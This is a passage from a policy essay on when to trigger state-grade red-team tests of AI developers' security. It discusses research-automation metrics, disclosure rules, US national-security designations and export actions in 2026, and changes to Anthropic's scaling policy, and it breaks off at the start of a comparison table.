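These objections are mostly sound, though the essay dismisses the leading indicator a little too quickly. An agent could reach superhuman level before producing six months of faster progress, so a good test for that level might provide an earlier trigger, but OpenAI hasn't published one. The definitions may also change, since *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026.

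The High level is a better starting point for a trigger. OpenAI wants to have made significant progress on security and safety research by the time a model reaches High, because large investments must be in place before a model reaches Critical. The same reasoning supports a lead time, although OpenAI gives no dates.

### Tasks, productivity and progress

People often confuse three measurements of research automation: the share of tasks that AI agents complete, researcher productivity (how much more a researcher gets done in a week), and the overall speed of progress (how quickly the developer's models improve). A large rise in the share of tasks that agents complete can produce a much smaller rise in the speed of progress.

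A simple formula shows why. Suppose AI does a share *s* of the work at ten times the human speed, and people do the rest at their usual speed:

> overall speed = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/10)

If AI takes over half the work on a project that used to last 100 days, people still need 50 days for their half and the AI needs five for the other. The project now lasts 55 days, so it runs 100/55 ≈ 1.8 times as fast.

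| Share of work done by AI | Length of the 100-day project | Overall speed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 55 days | 1.8 times |
| 56 per cent | 50 days | 2 times |
| 75 per cent | 33 days | 3.1 times |
| 90 per cent | 19 days | 5.3 times |
| 100 per cent | 10 days | 10 times |

Most of the acceleration comes as automation approaches 100 per cent. Going from 90 to 100 per cent nearly doubles the speed, although it saves only nine days. The first 50 per cent of automation saves 45 days but less than doubles the speed.

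The table also makes the argument for SL5 more precise. If "ten times" refers to the speed of the tasks AI has taken over, overall research may be only twice as fast. If it refers to overall progress, AI has to do everything at ten times human speed. Defenders of the argument accept that the first case is less urgent when other bottlenecks slow progress, but they would still want SL5.

The formula leaves out several things. People have to check the AI's work, and if checking takes a tenth of the time the work used to take, the speedup at 90 per cent automation falls from 5.3 times to 3.6 times. Experiments also have to wait for chips. If 40 per cent of a project's time goes on training runs that AI can't shorten, automating everything else makes the project only 2.2 times as fast. On the other hand, the formula doesn't count the extra work agents can do, such as trying hundreds of ideas that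 nobody would have had time for.

In Anthropic's example, half of normal progress comes from having more compute, which automated research may not increase. If compute only triples in a year, doubling the speed of overall progress to an 81-fold gain would require algorithms to become 27 times as efficient, which is three years' normal improvement. Research would have to run three times as fast, not twice, and AI would have to do about 74 per cent of the work instead of 56. A rule triggered at "double the speed" must therefore specify whether it means the speed of research or of overall progress. Otherwise, the developer and the regulator could disagree by 18 percentage points about how much automation triggers it.

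### What the 2026 measurements show

OpenAI published two reports on its own research in autumn 2026 under the same main title. The September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI warned that overall progress probably would not keep up with its measures of activity, because research has many other bottlenecks.

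The follow-up in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), looked at tasks that staff had given to agents. OpenAI estimated that in October agents completed, unaided, 46 per cent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Success depended heavily on the kind of work. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of those that involved writing complex code for running models.

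This design has the advantage of using real tasks, but researchers choose what to delegate, so the mix of tasks may have changed between March and October. If staff learned not to delegate jobs that agents do badly, the success rate would rise even if the agents stayed the same. If staff began delegating harder tasks, the figures would understate the agents' improvement. Either way, 46 per cent isn't the share *s* in the formula, because it covers only tasks of a certain length that people had already decided to delegate.

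Success at delegated tasks also doesn't show that agents can invent anything. A stricter test would be to ask them to devise a training method as good as one that human researchers published after the models' training data ended. If the models had already seen the method, they could simply repeat it.

There is some evidence on more open-ended work. IFP describes an Anthropic project on an open problem in AI safety, in which the company's models improved performance by 97 per cent, while two human researchers improved it by 23 per cent, given five to seven days each. The work went beyond coding, because the models had to propose and test hypotheses. But progress is easier when each attempt gets a score than when researchers must also decide whether a question is worth asking.

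Agents do more and more of the engineering, but IFP finds weaker evidence of research taste, the ability to decide which experiments are worth trying. In September, OpenAI reported that people still set its research priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue. A task-completion trigger could therefore fire while people still made most of the important decisions. That may be acceptable for a security rule, because a state with good scientists of its own might steal a model just for its engineering ability.

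The evidence on overall speed is less clear. IFP reports that Anthropic's benchmarking showed a faster trend beginning with its Mythos models, while an independent index from the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August. In November, *The Epoch Brief* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored above the index's earlier trend. One result above the trend doesn't establish that the pace of progress has doubled, or show whether automation, more chips or something else was responsible.

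A model has nevertheless crossed a threshold set by its developer. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is its first externally released model to reach High for self-improvement. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol did not reach that level. The finding added little to OpenAI's formal security duties, because the company already required its High security standard for any model rated High in cybersecurity, and GPT-6.2 Astra was rated Critical in that category. The phrase "externally released" leaves open whether an unreleased model reached High for self-improvement earlier, and a thief would want that model just as much.

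### Who could see it coming?

A developer can measure automation by counting its agents' tasks, reading their logs and asking its researchers how much time the agents save. Outsiders have to rely on published models, job advertisements, chip purchases and whatever the company chooses to report. In November 2026, the evaluation organisation METR reported that research skills in public models were rising fast and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Even a perfect evaluation of public models would miss the stronger ones that developers use internally.

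Measuring the results of research takes especially long. In the worked example on lead time, the weights were worth stealing from month −1, and authorisation, testing, repair and retesting took 12 months. If staff start using the model at month 0 and OpenAI's lagging indicator requires six months of faster progress, the trigger fires at month +6 at the earliest. Even then, the weights are exposed for 19 months, compared with 13 if the trigger is an evaluation of the finished model.

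A drafter could try to catch the acceleration earlier, but the change may then be too small to detect. Suppose AI's share of the work rises by two percentage points a month. To leave 12 months before research doubles in speed, the trigger must fire when the share is about 32 per cent. By the formula, research is then only 1.4 times as fast as before. Estimates of algorithmic progress are much less precise than that. The essay on OpenAI's threshold cites one with a 95 per cent range of 4.5 to 14.3 months, a roughly threefold spread. A regulator would probably detect a 1.4-fold change in overall progress only in hindsight.

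The choice between twofold and fivefold speed also matters. If the share rises by two points a month, a developer would reach double speed at 56 per cent and five times the speed at 89 per cent, about 17 months later. Waiting for OpenAI's fivefold figure would therefore use up more than the 12 months that testing and repair take in the example.

Because the change is gradual, it also has no obvious date. Two honest experts could disagree by six months about when the same company crossed the threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its research threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore published the risk report that a crossing would have required. A testing rule could likewise require testing whenever a crossing can't be confidently ruled out,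 as long as testers have enough capacity.

### Earlier warning from task trends

Task measurements can change well before overall progress does, so they are better suited to early warning. One common measure is the time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Evaluators base task length on their estimate of how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with an eight-hour time horizon completes about half the tasks that would take that person a working day.

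The essay on OpenAI's threshold proposes halting development when METR's estimate of the time horizon passes two months, with an independent body doing the evaluation. The author chose two months because a good researcher might need that long to write a paper that a leading AI conference would accept, but admits the figure is somewhat arbitrary. A drafter could use the same measure to trigger a security test without adopting the halt.

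A time horizon of two months is too late for a testing trigger if models with that ability are already worth stealing. The drafter needs a shorter warning threshold:

> warning horizon = danger horizon / 2^(months needed / doubling time)

The essay assumes that horizons double every 3.5 months, while IFP cites a rate of about seven months. Two months contain about 43 working days. If testing and repair take 12 months, the results are very different:

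| Doubling time | Growth in 12 months | Warning horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | 10.8 times | 4 working days |
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 13 working days |

A drafter who assumed the slower rate and set the warning at 13 working days would have only about six months if the faster rate were right. Four days is the safer choice, even though the test may then come a year too early. Testing early would do fairly little harm, since many of the repairs would also protect later models.

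However, long tasks are expensive to calibrate because someone has to estimate how long a person would need, and paying several experts to spend two months on the same problem is rarely practical. A warning threshold set at tasks that take a person a few days is easier to test than the danger level itself. Evaluators would also need access to internal models, since waiting for a release could use up much of the warning time.

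OpenAI's task data could provide another trend. The success rate rose by 23 percentage points in seven months, or 3.3 points a month. At that rate, it would reach 80 per cent in about August 2027. But two measurements can't show whether the rise is steady, and success at short tasks may level off while progress on longer ones continues. A rule based on this trend would require running the same tasks every quarter and adding new, longer ones.

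Companies' forecasts may give more notice than any measurement. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. If testing and repair took 12 months, the red team's authorisation would have to begin by March 2027. If the repairs alone took 24 months, as they might for buildings and networks, the whole process would take 30 months and should have begun in September 2025. According to IFP, METR's simple forecasting model predicts that more than 99 per cent of AI research tasks will be automated in 2032. On that forecast, even the 30-month process could start as late as mid-2029.

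A drafter doesn't have to decide which forecast is right, because the rule could apply when a developer's own plan calls for an automated researcher within 30 months. This would cover OpenAI now, and a developer could hardly object to a rule based on its own goal. Developers might stop announcing such goals, though, so the rule would have to require a confidential copy of the research plan rather than rely on press releases.

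### Making developers disclose

Existing law gives outsiders little of the information they would need. According to IFP, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require safety frameworks that cover internally deployed models, but neither requires disclosure specific to automated research.

Pending federal bills would go further. The FRONTIER Act would have developers regularly send the Commerce Department a confidential summary of catastrophic risks from internal use. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, would require a report on an internal model that has shown it can "materially accelerate or automate" AI research "when unprompted". This clause seems close to a ready-made trigger, but a drafter who copied it should delete "when unprompted", because a developer could argue that its agents work only on tasks that staff give them.

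IFP lists measurements that would be more useful than a general risk summary:

- how research staffing and the use of AI change over time
- how often people review or step in on each type of task
- how much compute goes to experiments designed by AI and how much to those designed by people
- how far internal models are ahead of public ones

The split in compute between human-designed and AI-designed experiments is probably the best of these measures to use as a trigger. Data centres already log which jobs use their chips, so an inspector could check the split a developer reports against records that are hard to rewrite. But the developer could still have an employee approve every AI proposal and call the experiment human-designed, so the rule would need to define that term, for example by requiring that a person wrote the hypothesis and chose the main settings before the run.

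IFP prefers that developers publish these measurements voluntarily, and would limit legal mandates to risk management, incidents, whistleblowers and the documents that describe how models should behave. Voluntary publication may be enough to inform public debate, but not to trigger a test. OpenAI's task figures are currently good publicity. If the next increase triggered a state-grade red-team test, the company would have reason to delay reporting it or to change what counts as a completed task. A testing rule therefore needs mandatory reporting with fixed definitions, although the developer could send the figures to a government agency in confidence.

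Disclosure also takes time. If developers report each quarter and need a month to prepare the figures, a change on the first day of a quarter reaches the agency four months later. With AI's share of the work rising by two percentage points a month, the warning threshold would have to fall from 32 to 24 per cent to allow for that delay. IFP suggests that the government's AI centre, CAISI, place staff inside frontier developers. This could remove most of the delay, because the staff would see new internal deployments directly, but they would need enough independence to avoid adopting the company's point of view.

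A planned change in agents' permissions may be the easiest event to assign a date to. Anthropic's regular risk reports have to cover any internal model that the company deploys for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". Someone must decide to give agents that much freedom and computing power, and the decision leaves a record. A rule could require the developer to give notice 12 months before the change, when it plans the necessary systems. A developer could still expand its agents' freedom in small steps without one big decision, so the rule should also limit how much compute agents may use without human approval of each experiment.

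### Slowing the research down

The trigger could also provide more lead time if the developer moved more slowly towards full automation. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

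IFP found the letter's request too vague and turned it into an if-then rule. Experts would first identify the kinds of automated research likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a developer passed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and researchers to other work, such as serving customers, developing new applications, making automated research safer or strengthening society's defences. IFP stresses that AI capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today, and it doesn't claim that current automation justifies slowing down.

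A security rule would benefit from the extra time that pacing could provide. In the example with a 32 per cent share, growth of two percentage points a month leaves 12 months before research doubles in speed. If pacing cut growth to one point a month, 24 months would remain. The red team would have time to finish testing, and the developer could make repairs that take longer. Some of the researchers moved off automated research could also help with the security work.

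Pacing delays more valuable models but does not protect weights that already exist. A thief who took the current research model could use it to automate AI research at full speed while the developer held back. Pacing therefore makes early security testing more important, because a theft could cancel the extra time it was meant to provide. IFP recommends that defence and intelligence agencies agree on guidelines for protecting weights and try them out in a government facility.

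The proposal can't yet serve as a trigger because IFP leaves the thresholds to future work by CAISI. Choosing them will involve the same difficulties with tasks, productivity and overall progress, and the stakes will be higher because a developer that crosses one could lose much of its research capacity. That prospect would give developers an even stronger motive to report low figures. It may be wiser to let a low automation threshold trigger the security test and a higher one trigger any slowdown, so that a developer can report the first signs of automation honestly without risking its whole research programme.

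## Using national-security designation as the trigger

Figures on compute, capabilities and automation come mostly from the developer, which may have reasons to report them late. A national-security designation depends less on the developer, because officials can act on any evidence they have, including secret intelligence. They could in principle designate a site before the first chip arrives. But the US government set up one designation process for frontier models in 2026 and improvised another, and both work close to a model's release or after it.

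### Four things a government can designate

Governments can make national-security designations at very different times. When a government designates one of its own programmes, such as a contract to build a model for intelligence analysis, officials know about the project before anyone orders chips because they write the contract. But the weights that a foreign state most wants may belong to a commercial model that no government ordered.

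Officials can also designate a data centre, either when the developer orders chips for it or when it starts operating. This covers every model on the site but not copies of their weights elsewhere. Designating a developer covers all its sites, its staff and its research secrets. The rule would then need a schedule of tests, as it would with a spending trigger.

A model is the most precise thing to designate and usually the last to become available. On the timetable of the worked example, with 12 months of work to finish before month −1, a designation has to come by month −13. The dates in this table are invented but plausible:

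| What the government designates | When | Lead time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own programme | Month −24, when officials approve it | 23 months | 11 months to spare |
| A data centre, at the chip order | Month −18 | 17 months | 5 months to spare |
| A developer, after an earlier model shows its value | Month −14 | 13 months | 1 month to spare |
| A data centre, when it goes into service | Month −4 | 3 months | 9 months exposed |
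| A model in training | Month −3 | 2 months | 10 months exposed |
| A model already on sale | Month +3 | −4 months | 16 months exposed |

A designation can be the earliest trigger or the latest, depending on what officials choose to designate.

### The executive order of June 2026

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, traces the US process to an announcement in April 2026 that Anthropic's new model, Mythos, had formidable hacking abilities. President Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). On 2 June he signed a reduced version in private. This order, executive order 14409 (the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and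 Security*, 2026), set up the voluntary testing programme in which the NSA has a key role.

The order gave agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmarking process for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Keeping the benchmark secret stops developers from training a model on the questions or aiming for a score just below the threshold. It also means that a developer can't work out in advance whether its next model will be covered.

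The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of the cybersecurity agency CISA and others. The order is a little unclear about what the director decides, since "such a determination" could mean setting the threshold, labelling a particular model, or both. If the director only sets the threshold, labelling a model mostly means reading its score, but if the director also labels each model, every case leaves room for judgement.

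A developer can ask the government whether a model "under development" meets the definition, so the label can come before training ends. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government together choose these organisations, which get the model early partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The law firm A&O Shearman's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on AI and Cybersecurity* notes that the order contains no criteria for choosing them.

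The 30 days therefore run up to the partners' access, which may come well before public release. If a developer planned to give partners a model on 1 October, the government could have access from 1 September. Suppose a state-grade red team with standing permission also began that day, and each stage took as long as in the worked example. The team would finish its attack around 1 December, and the developer would finish repairs in June and pass the retest in July, nine months after the partners got the model.

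*The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, reports that an earlier draft had a longer window, which the final order cut to 30 days. BGR considers the voluntary arrangement a workable starting point, even if some people dislike the length of the window. It may well be workable for measuring what a model can do, but in a security test that includes repairs, even 90 days would cover only the attack phase.

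### The order tests the model, not the locks

This process doesn't test whether someone could steal the weights. The order's opening section says US policy includes protecting intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries", but the section on frontier models requires no inspection of a developer's defences. Its conditions on cybersecurity and insider risk apply to the government's own access to the model. They may prevent a leak through the government, but they don't fix vulnerabilities in the developer's network.

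The label may even give more organizations access to a model. Another part of the order directs CISA to help federal agencies, local authorities and operators such as rural hospitals get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". The aim of letting defenders find flaws before attackers do is sensible, and partners can use a model through the developer's servers without receiving a copy of the weights. But if some partners run the model on their own machines, a red team would have to attack those machines as well.

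The benchmark also measures only cyber skills. A model that could automate much of a rival state's AI research but was no better than good at hacking might fall below the threshold, even though its weights were the most valuable in the country. To attach a state-grade test to the "covered frontier model" label, a drafter would need to add other grounds for designation.

Attaching the test to the designation would have one benefit, because the NSA would already know about the model and has people who can carry out the attack. It would also create a conflict of interest. An agency short of testers could reduce its workload by setting the threshold a little higher, and since the threshold is secret, nobody outside government could tell.

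### A framework that few people have read

The agencies met their 1 August deadline. Two days later, *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

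By then, a coalition of groups from the left and the right was calling for the framework to be published. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that the companies that had read the rules were the large ones. Developers of open-source models had largely been left out of the preview. If a framework like this triggered security tests, a large developer could start fixing its defences a year ahead, while a start-up might learn of the rule only when the red team contacted it.

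Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued federal agencies for the documents. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) describes a concern that the framework could hide corruption and political manipulation of AI models. In mid-September the government released 132 pages of records, which revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The two sides also reached an agreement that month. In November the White House's cyber office declined to produce key documents despite that agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

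The government has good reason to keep the benchmark's questions secret, since publishing them would spoil the test, but that reason doesn't apply to the procedure. An agency could publish who decides, how long a decision takes, what a developer must do afterwards and how it can object, without revealing any questions. Developers need all of this information to prepare, and it wouldn't help a foreign spy much.

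### Export controls on two released models

On 12 June, ten days after the government signed the order, the Commerce Department separately ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), summarising an argument by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, explains that this restriction amounted to a worldwide shutdown because Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality at that scale.

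The reported cause of the recall had little to do with theft. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. According to Anthropic, the government believed it had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5. Anthropic replied that the risk was no different from that of models already on the market, and objected to recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users over one narrow potential jailbreak.

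About two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that there were now enough safeguards for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. His letter, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, lifted the licence requirement for a list of organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. The exemption for Anthropic's employees suggests that the original order had barred some of the company's staff from using its model. Both models were available again by 1 July.

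#### A doubtful legal basis

Export controls normally govern goods and technology that leave the country, but US rules can also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export. That rule is awkward to apply to a chatbot. An essay in the Harvard Law Review points out that a user has only potential access to answers the model hasn't written yet, and Commerce's export bureau has said that potential access doesn't count as a release.

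The Biden administration wrote a rule that put model weights on the control list, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. According to Lawfare, the June action was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model, and its legal strength depends on whether the controls apply to the weights, to dangerous outputs or to any use of the model. Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models* quotes a critic, Phillips-Robins, who argues that the export rules are "not a roving license to ban unsafe products" and that the administration should ask Congress for a law about dangerous models.

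A control on weights would come closer to addressing theft, but export law mainly restricts who may receive an item. It would forbid Anthropic to send the weights abroad without a licence. That wouldn't stop a thief, and Anthropic could comply fully while its defences remained weak.

#### Too late to protect the weights

The June action shows that a government can designate a model very quickly. One letter took two leading products off the market. But it only stopped people from using the models through Anthropic's service, and the weights stayed where they were. A foreign intelligence service that already had a copy could still have used it, and one that was still trying to get in would have faced the same defences as before.

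The jailbreak also matters little to a thief, who can train the safeguards out of stolen weights. So even if the government was right about Fable 5, the evidence showed only a weakness in the public product, not whether the servers were secure.

The government also could not easily have kept the models offline long enough to test and repair those defences. The restrictions lasted 19 days, while the full process in the worked example takes 12 months. Once hundreds of millions of people use a model, they lose something every week it is offline, and the pressure to restore it grows. Far fewer people would notice a delay before release.

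The Center for American Progress argues that the export controls turned the voluntary framework into "an emerging system of de facto licensing". R Street, which usually opposes regulation, similarly describes the directive as the compulsory preclearance that the order had disclaimed, with even less process. If they are right, developers now have a strong reason to join the voluntary framework, since staying out could lead to something worse. But developers that join for this reason still don't know which defences they must have.

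### Hazard levels and resident examiners

A newer proposal would check those defences while the model is still in development. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) is an unsigned policy paper that names no sponsor, which makes its chances in Congress hard to judge. It proposes that federal agencies sort AI models into hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards. The standards agency NIST would do this with the Energy Department's national laboratories and with defence, intelligence and health agencies, and they would publish the levels within six months.

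The AI levels are modeled on the hazard categories that the Energy Department uses for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) set for laboratories. They would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would test the levels against real incidents. This is broader than the June order's cyber benchmark, but it still leaves out a model whose main value to a thief is speeding up AI research.

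Teams of federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, as they already do at large banks and nuclear power plants. The Pentagon similarly stations staff in weapons factories to watch production. The examiners would have full access to buildings and models, review safeguards "as models are built", and check whether those safeguards protect each model from theft and misuse. They would deal only with national security, so they would have no say over what a chatbot may discuss or how the company runs its business.

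This comes closer to state-grade testing than anything in the June order, because someone would have to examine protection against theft. It could also save time, because examiners who already know the buildings and networks could prepare the legal permission and clearances before a red team arrives and confirm each repair as the developer finishes it. In the worked example, dropping the two months for authorisation and the one for retesting would cut the process from 12 months to nine.

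However, the paper leaves much of the trigger open. It doesn't define "most advanced", and the thresholds for the hazard levels don't exist yet. It also doesn't specify which attackers the safeguards must stop. An examiner could check protection from theft by reading the access logs or by bringing in a team of 100 hackers. Unless the rules specify a class of attacker and require a live attack, resident examination could easily become a permanent audit.

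Biosafety levels also differ from AI hazard levels in timing. A laboratory that plans to work with a known virus can look up the level and build a suitable room before it starts, whereas an AI developer doesn't know exactly what its next model will be able to do until it has trained it. Agencies could assign a provisional level from a forecast and lower it later if the model turned out to be less dangerous. If they waited for the finished model, setting the hazard level would amount to a capability evaluation and would happen just as late.

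Resident examiners would also add a few people with wide access to each company's secrets. A foreign intelligence service could try to recruit them, as it would employees, so the red team should target them too.

### What other industries do first

Older industries offer a partial answer to the timing problem. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study (Mitch, Malone et al., 2025), compares US security rules for nuclear plants, chemical sites, the power grid, health records, payment cards and government contractors, and includes interviews with 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. Some of these regimes, but not all, require security to be in place before the dangerous material arrives.

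| Regime | What brings a site or firm under the rules | Security before the hazard arrives? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power plants | Applying for a licence to operate | Yes |
| Contractors with classified information | Seeking access to the information | Yes |
| Cloud services for federal agencies | Seeking authorisation for government use | Yes, though some agencies have used uncertified services |
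| High-risk chemical sites | Holding certain quantities of dangerous chemicals | Not necessarily |

A company can't run a nuclear plant without a licence, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can suspend or revoke the licence if security falls short. The chemical rules, by contrast, covered a site once it possessed enough of a listed chemical, but the site had to write a security plan and meet 18 performance standards only after the government designated it as high-risk. That delay was tolerable for chemicals because a tank of chlorine keeps its value to a thief while the owner builds a fence, and the owner can guard the same tank for decades. A model's weights may be most valuable in their first few months, so a similar delay could leave them poorly protected when theft would matter most.

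An AI version of the nuclear licence would forbid a developer to load protected weights into a data centre until the site had passed its test. If the red team or the repairs ran late, that would delay the developer rather than expose the model. The delay could be very expensive, because a building full of idle chips would lose value every month. The rule would also work only for new sites, because existing data centres already hold weights. It would probably need an act of Congress, since the June order rules out using its framework to create a compulsory licence.

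The licence also doesn't determine which sites need it. Mitch and colleagues sketch an AI regime in which a body in the Commerce Department would assign developers to risk tiers by training compute. Developers in the top tier would face attacks by red teams from the NSA or CISA, which already test defence contractors free of charge. Even in a regime modelled on nuclear plants, the government would therefore rely on a measurement to decide whom to designate. A designation adds legal force and a named decision-maker, but that person still needs a criterion for when to act.

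#### Designation without enough inspectors

The same study contains several warnings about what happens after designation. The electricity industry ran a voluntary security regime for years, and some companies didn't fully follow it. The industry's standards body asked for legal powers, which Congress granted in 2005. That history is a reason to doubt that a voluntary AI framework would work well, although the threat of export controls may make up for some of the missing authority.

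Checking compliance is as important as legal power. The Pentagon used to let contractors certify their own cybersecurity. In 2019 auditors checked a sample and found firms that lacked basics such as multifactor authentication. In health care, the number of investigators fell by 30 per cent between 2010 and 2023, to only 60 at one point, while complaints and data breaches rose. A government that designated 20 data centres but could test only three a year would create a similar backlog.

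Designations can also lapse or become outdated. Congress let the legal authority for the chemical rules expire in 2023, so the government can no longer enforce them. Before that, officials had gone more than ten years without updating the programme's cybersecurity guidance, and an AI rule would become outdated much faster.

Mitch and colleagues found too little public data on security performance to say which regime protects best. Their comparison is good evidence about when different rules take effect and how they fail, but it doesn't prove that a nuclear-style licence would keep out a leading state.

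### Secret evidence and official discretion

The best reason to include designation in a rule is that officials may know about risks that can't be measured. Suppose an intelligence service learns that a foreign agency has recruited an engineer at a mid-sized AI developer. The company is training a model well below the compute thresholds in current bills, and it has published no alarming test results. None of the other triggers would apply, but officials could use a designation to send in a red team within weeks.

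Intelligence agencies can miss a spy service's interest in a developer if the service hides it well, so the lack of a designation would be weak evidence that the developer is safe. Secret evidence is therefore more useful for adding companies to a list than for removing them.

An official with the discretion to designate a developer early can also decline to designate it at all, perhaps because the developer has friends in government or the administration dislikes regulation. A later president can also cancel an executive order, as Trump did with Biden's AI order in 2025. If designation were the only trigger, the testing programme could stop even though the threat had not changed.

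#### The risk of political use

The government's dealings with Anthropic show why companies might distrust this power. In February 2026, according to R Street, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. The company had refused to loosen contract terms that barred their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation it had never before applied to a US company. Anthropic sued, and the case was still pending when the export order arrived in June.

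A second article in Just Security notes that nobody has clearly explained why the government singled out Anthropic's models, which led some people to connect the June order with the earlier dispute. That connection is speculation, and officials may have had a sound security reason. But neither the public nor competitors worried about being singled out next can check.

The supply-chain label is also the clearest recent case of designating a developer rather than a model, but it marked the company as a danger to the government. A testing rule would designate a developer because it is a valuable target that needs protection. The law should clearly distinguish the two kinds of designation, or a company may fight a helpful security test because the word "designation" frightens its customers and investors.

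A state-grade test gives officials an unusually good view of a company, including its staff's weaknesses and perhaps their messages. A government could use this information to put pressure on a developer, so the official who negotiates its contracts with AI companies probably shouldn't also have the power to designate them.

#### Objecting to a secret decision

A developer can dispute a compute figure by producing its records, but it has much less evidence to offer against a decision based on a classified benchmark or an informant. By its terms, the June order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government, so a company would have to base a challenge on some other law.

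The law could let judges or a small panel with security clearances see the evidence and hear the developer's objections. They would need a short deadline, such as 30 days, and the legal and clearance work could continue in the meantime. In the worked example, authorisation takes two months, so the review would not add any delay. The developer might never see the most sensitive evidence, so this would be less than a full trial, but officials would at least have to give a written reason to someone outside their agency.

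#### Telling spies where to look

Publicly designating something shows foreign spies that the government considers it valuable. How much this helps them depends on what officials designate. Foreign intelligence services already know who the leading AI developers are, so naming them reveals almost nothing. Naming a data centre could reveal which of a company's many buildings holds the weights of its best models. Naming an unreleased model reveals that it exists and that its abilities worry the government, months before competitors would have found out.

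If officials published a national-security designation before the developer had finished strengthening its security, they would tell attackers which model was a valuable target while it was easiest to attack. Developers sometimes reveal this themselves. OpenAI was still strengthening Astra's protection when it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in the model. A government designation would be more credible than a developer's announcement and might come earlier.

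Keeping designations secret would avoid this but make the political problem worse, since nobody could see whether officials were picking on one company. A reasonable compromise is to publish the list of designated developers and keep the sites and models confidential. The government could also publish, after a delay, how many designations it had made and how many tests had followed. Foreign intelligence services would learn little from these totals, but Congress could use them to spot a failure to test, such as 12 designated sites and no tests.

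## Writing what must happen once a trigger fires

Suppose a rule fires when a developer orders chips, 18 months before the model is finished, and the red team attacks on schedule. In the worked example, the team finishes by month −13 and gives the developer a report describing three ways to reach the weights. If the rule requires nothing more, the developer can file the report without fixing anything, leaving all three routes open at month −1, when the weights become worth stealing.

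The drafter has to decide who orders the test, who performs it, what counts as a pass, how long repairs may take, what the developer must stop doing meanwhile, and who learns the result. Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from September 2023, is a good case study because the company has publicly revised it several times. The policy still has thresholds for the most dangerous capabilities, but the duty to protect the weights of models that cross them against states has become much weaker.

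### From requirement to recommendation

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) paired each capability threshold with a required safeguard, graded by AI Safety Level (ASL), a scale that doesn't match RAND's. ASL-3 security had to protect model weights from non-state thieves. ASL-4 security would protect them from state-level thieves, and Anthropic required at least that level for a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. Anthropic had not yet worked out what ASL-4 involved, so its strictest requirement had very little content.

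Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this system in February with two lists. The first contains what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, and the second contains recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic will not promise to follow alone. Protection against top-tier states moved to the second list, where it remains in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

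| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
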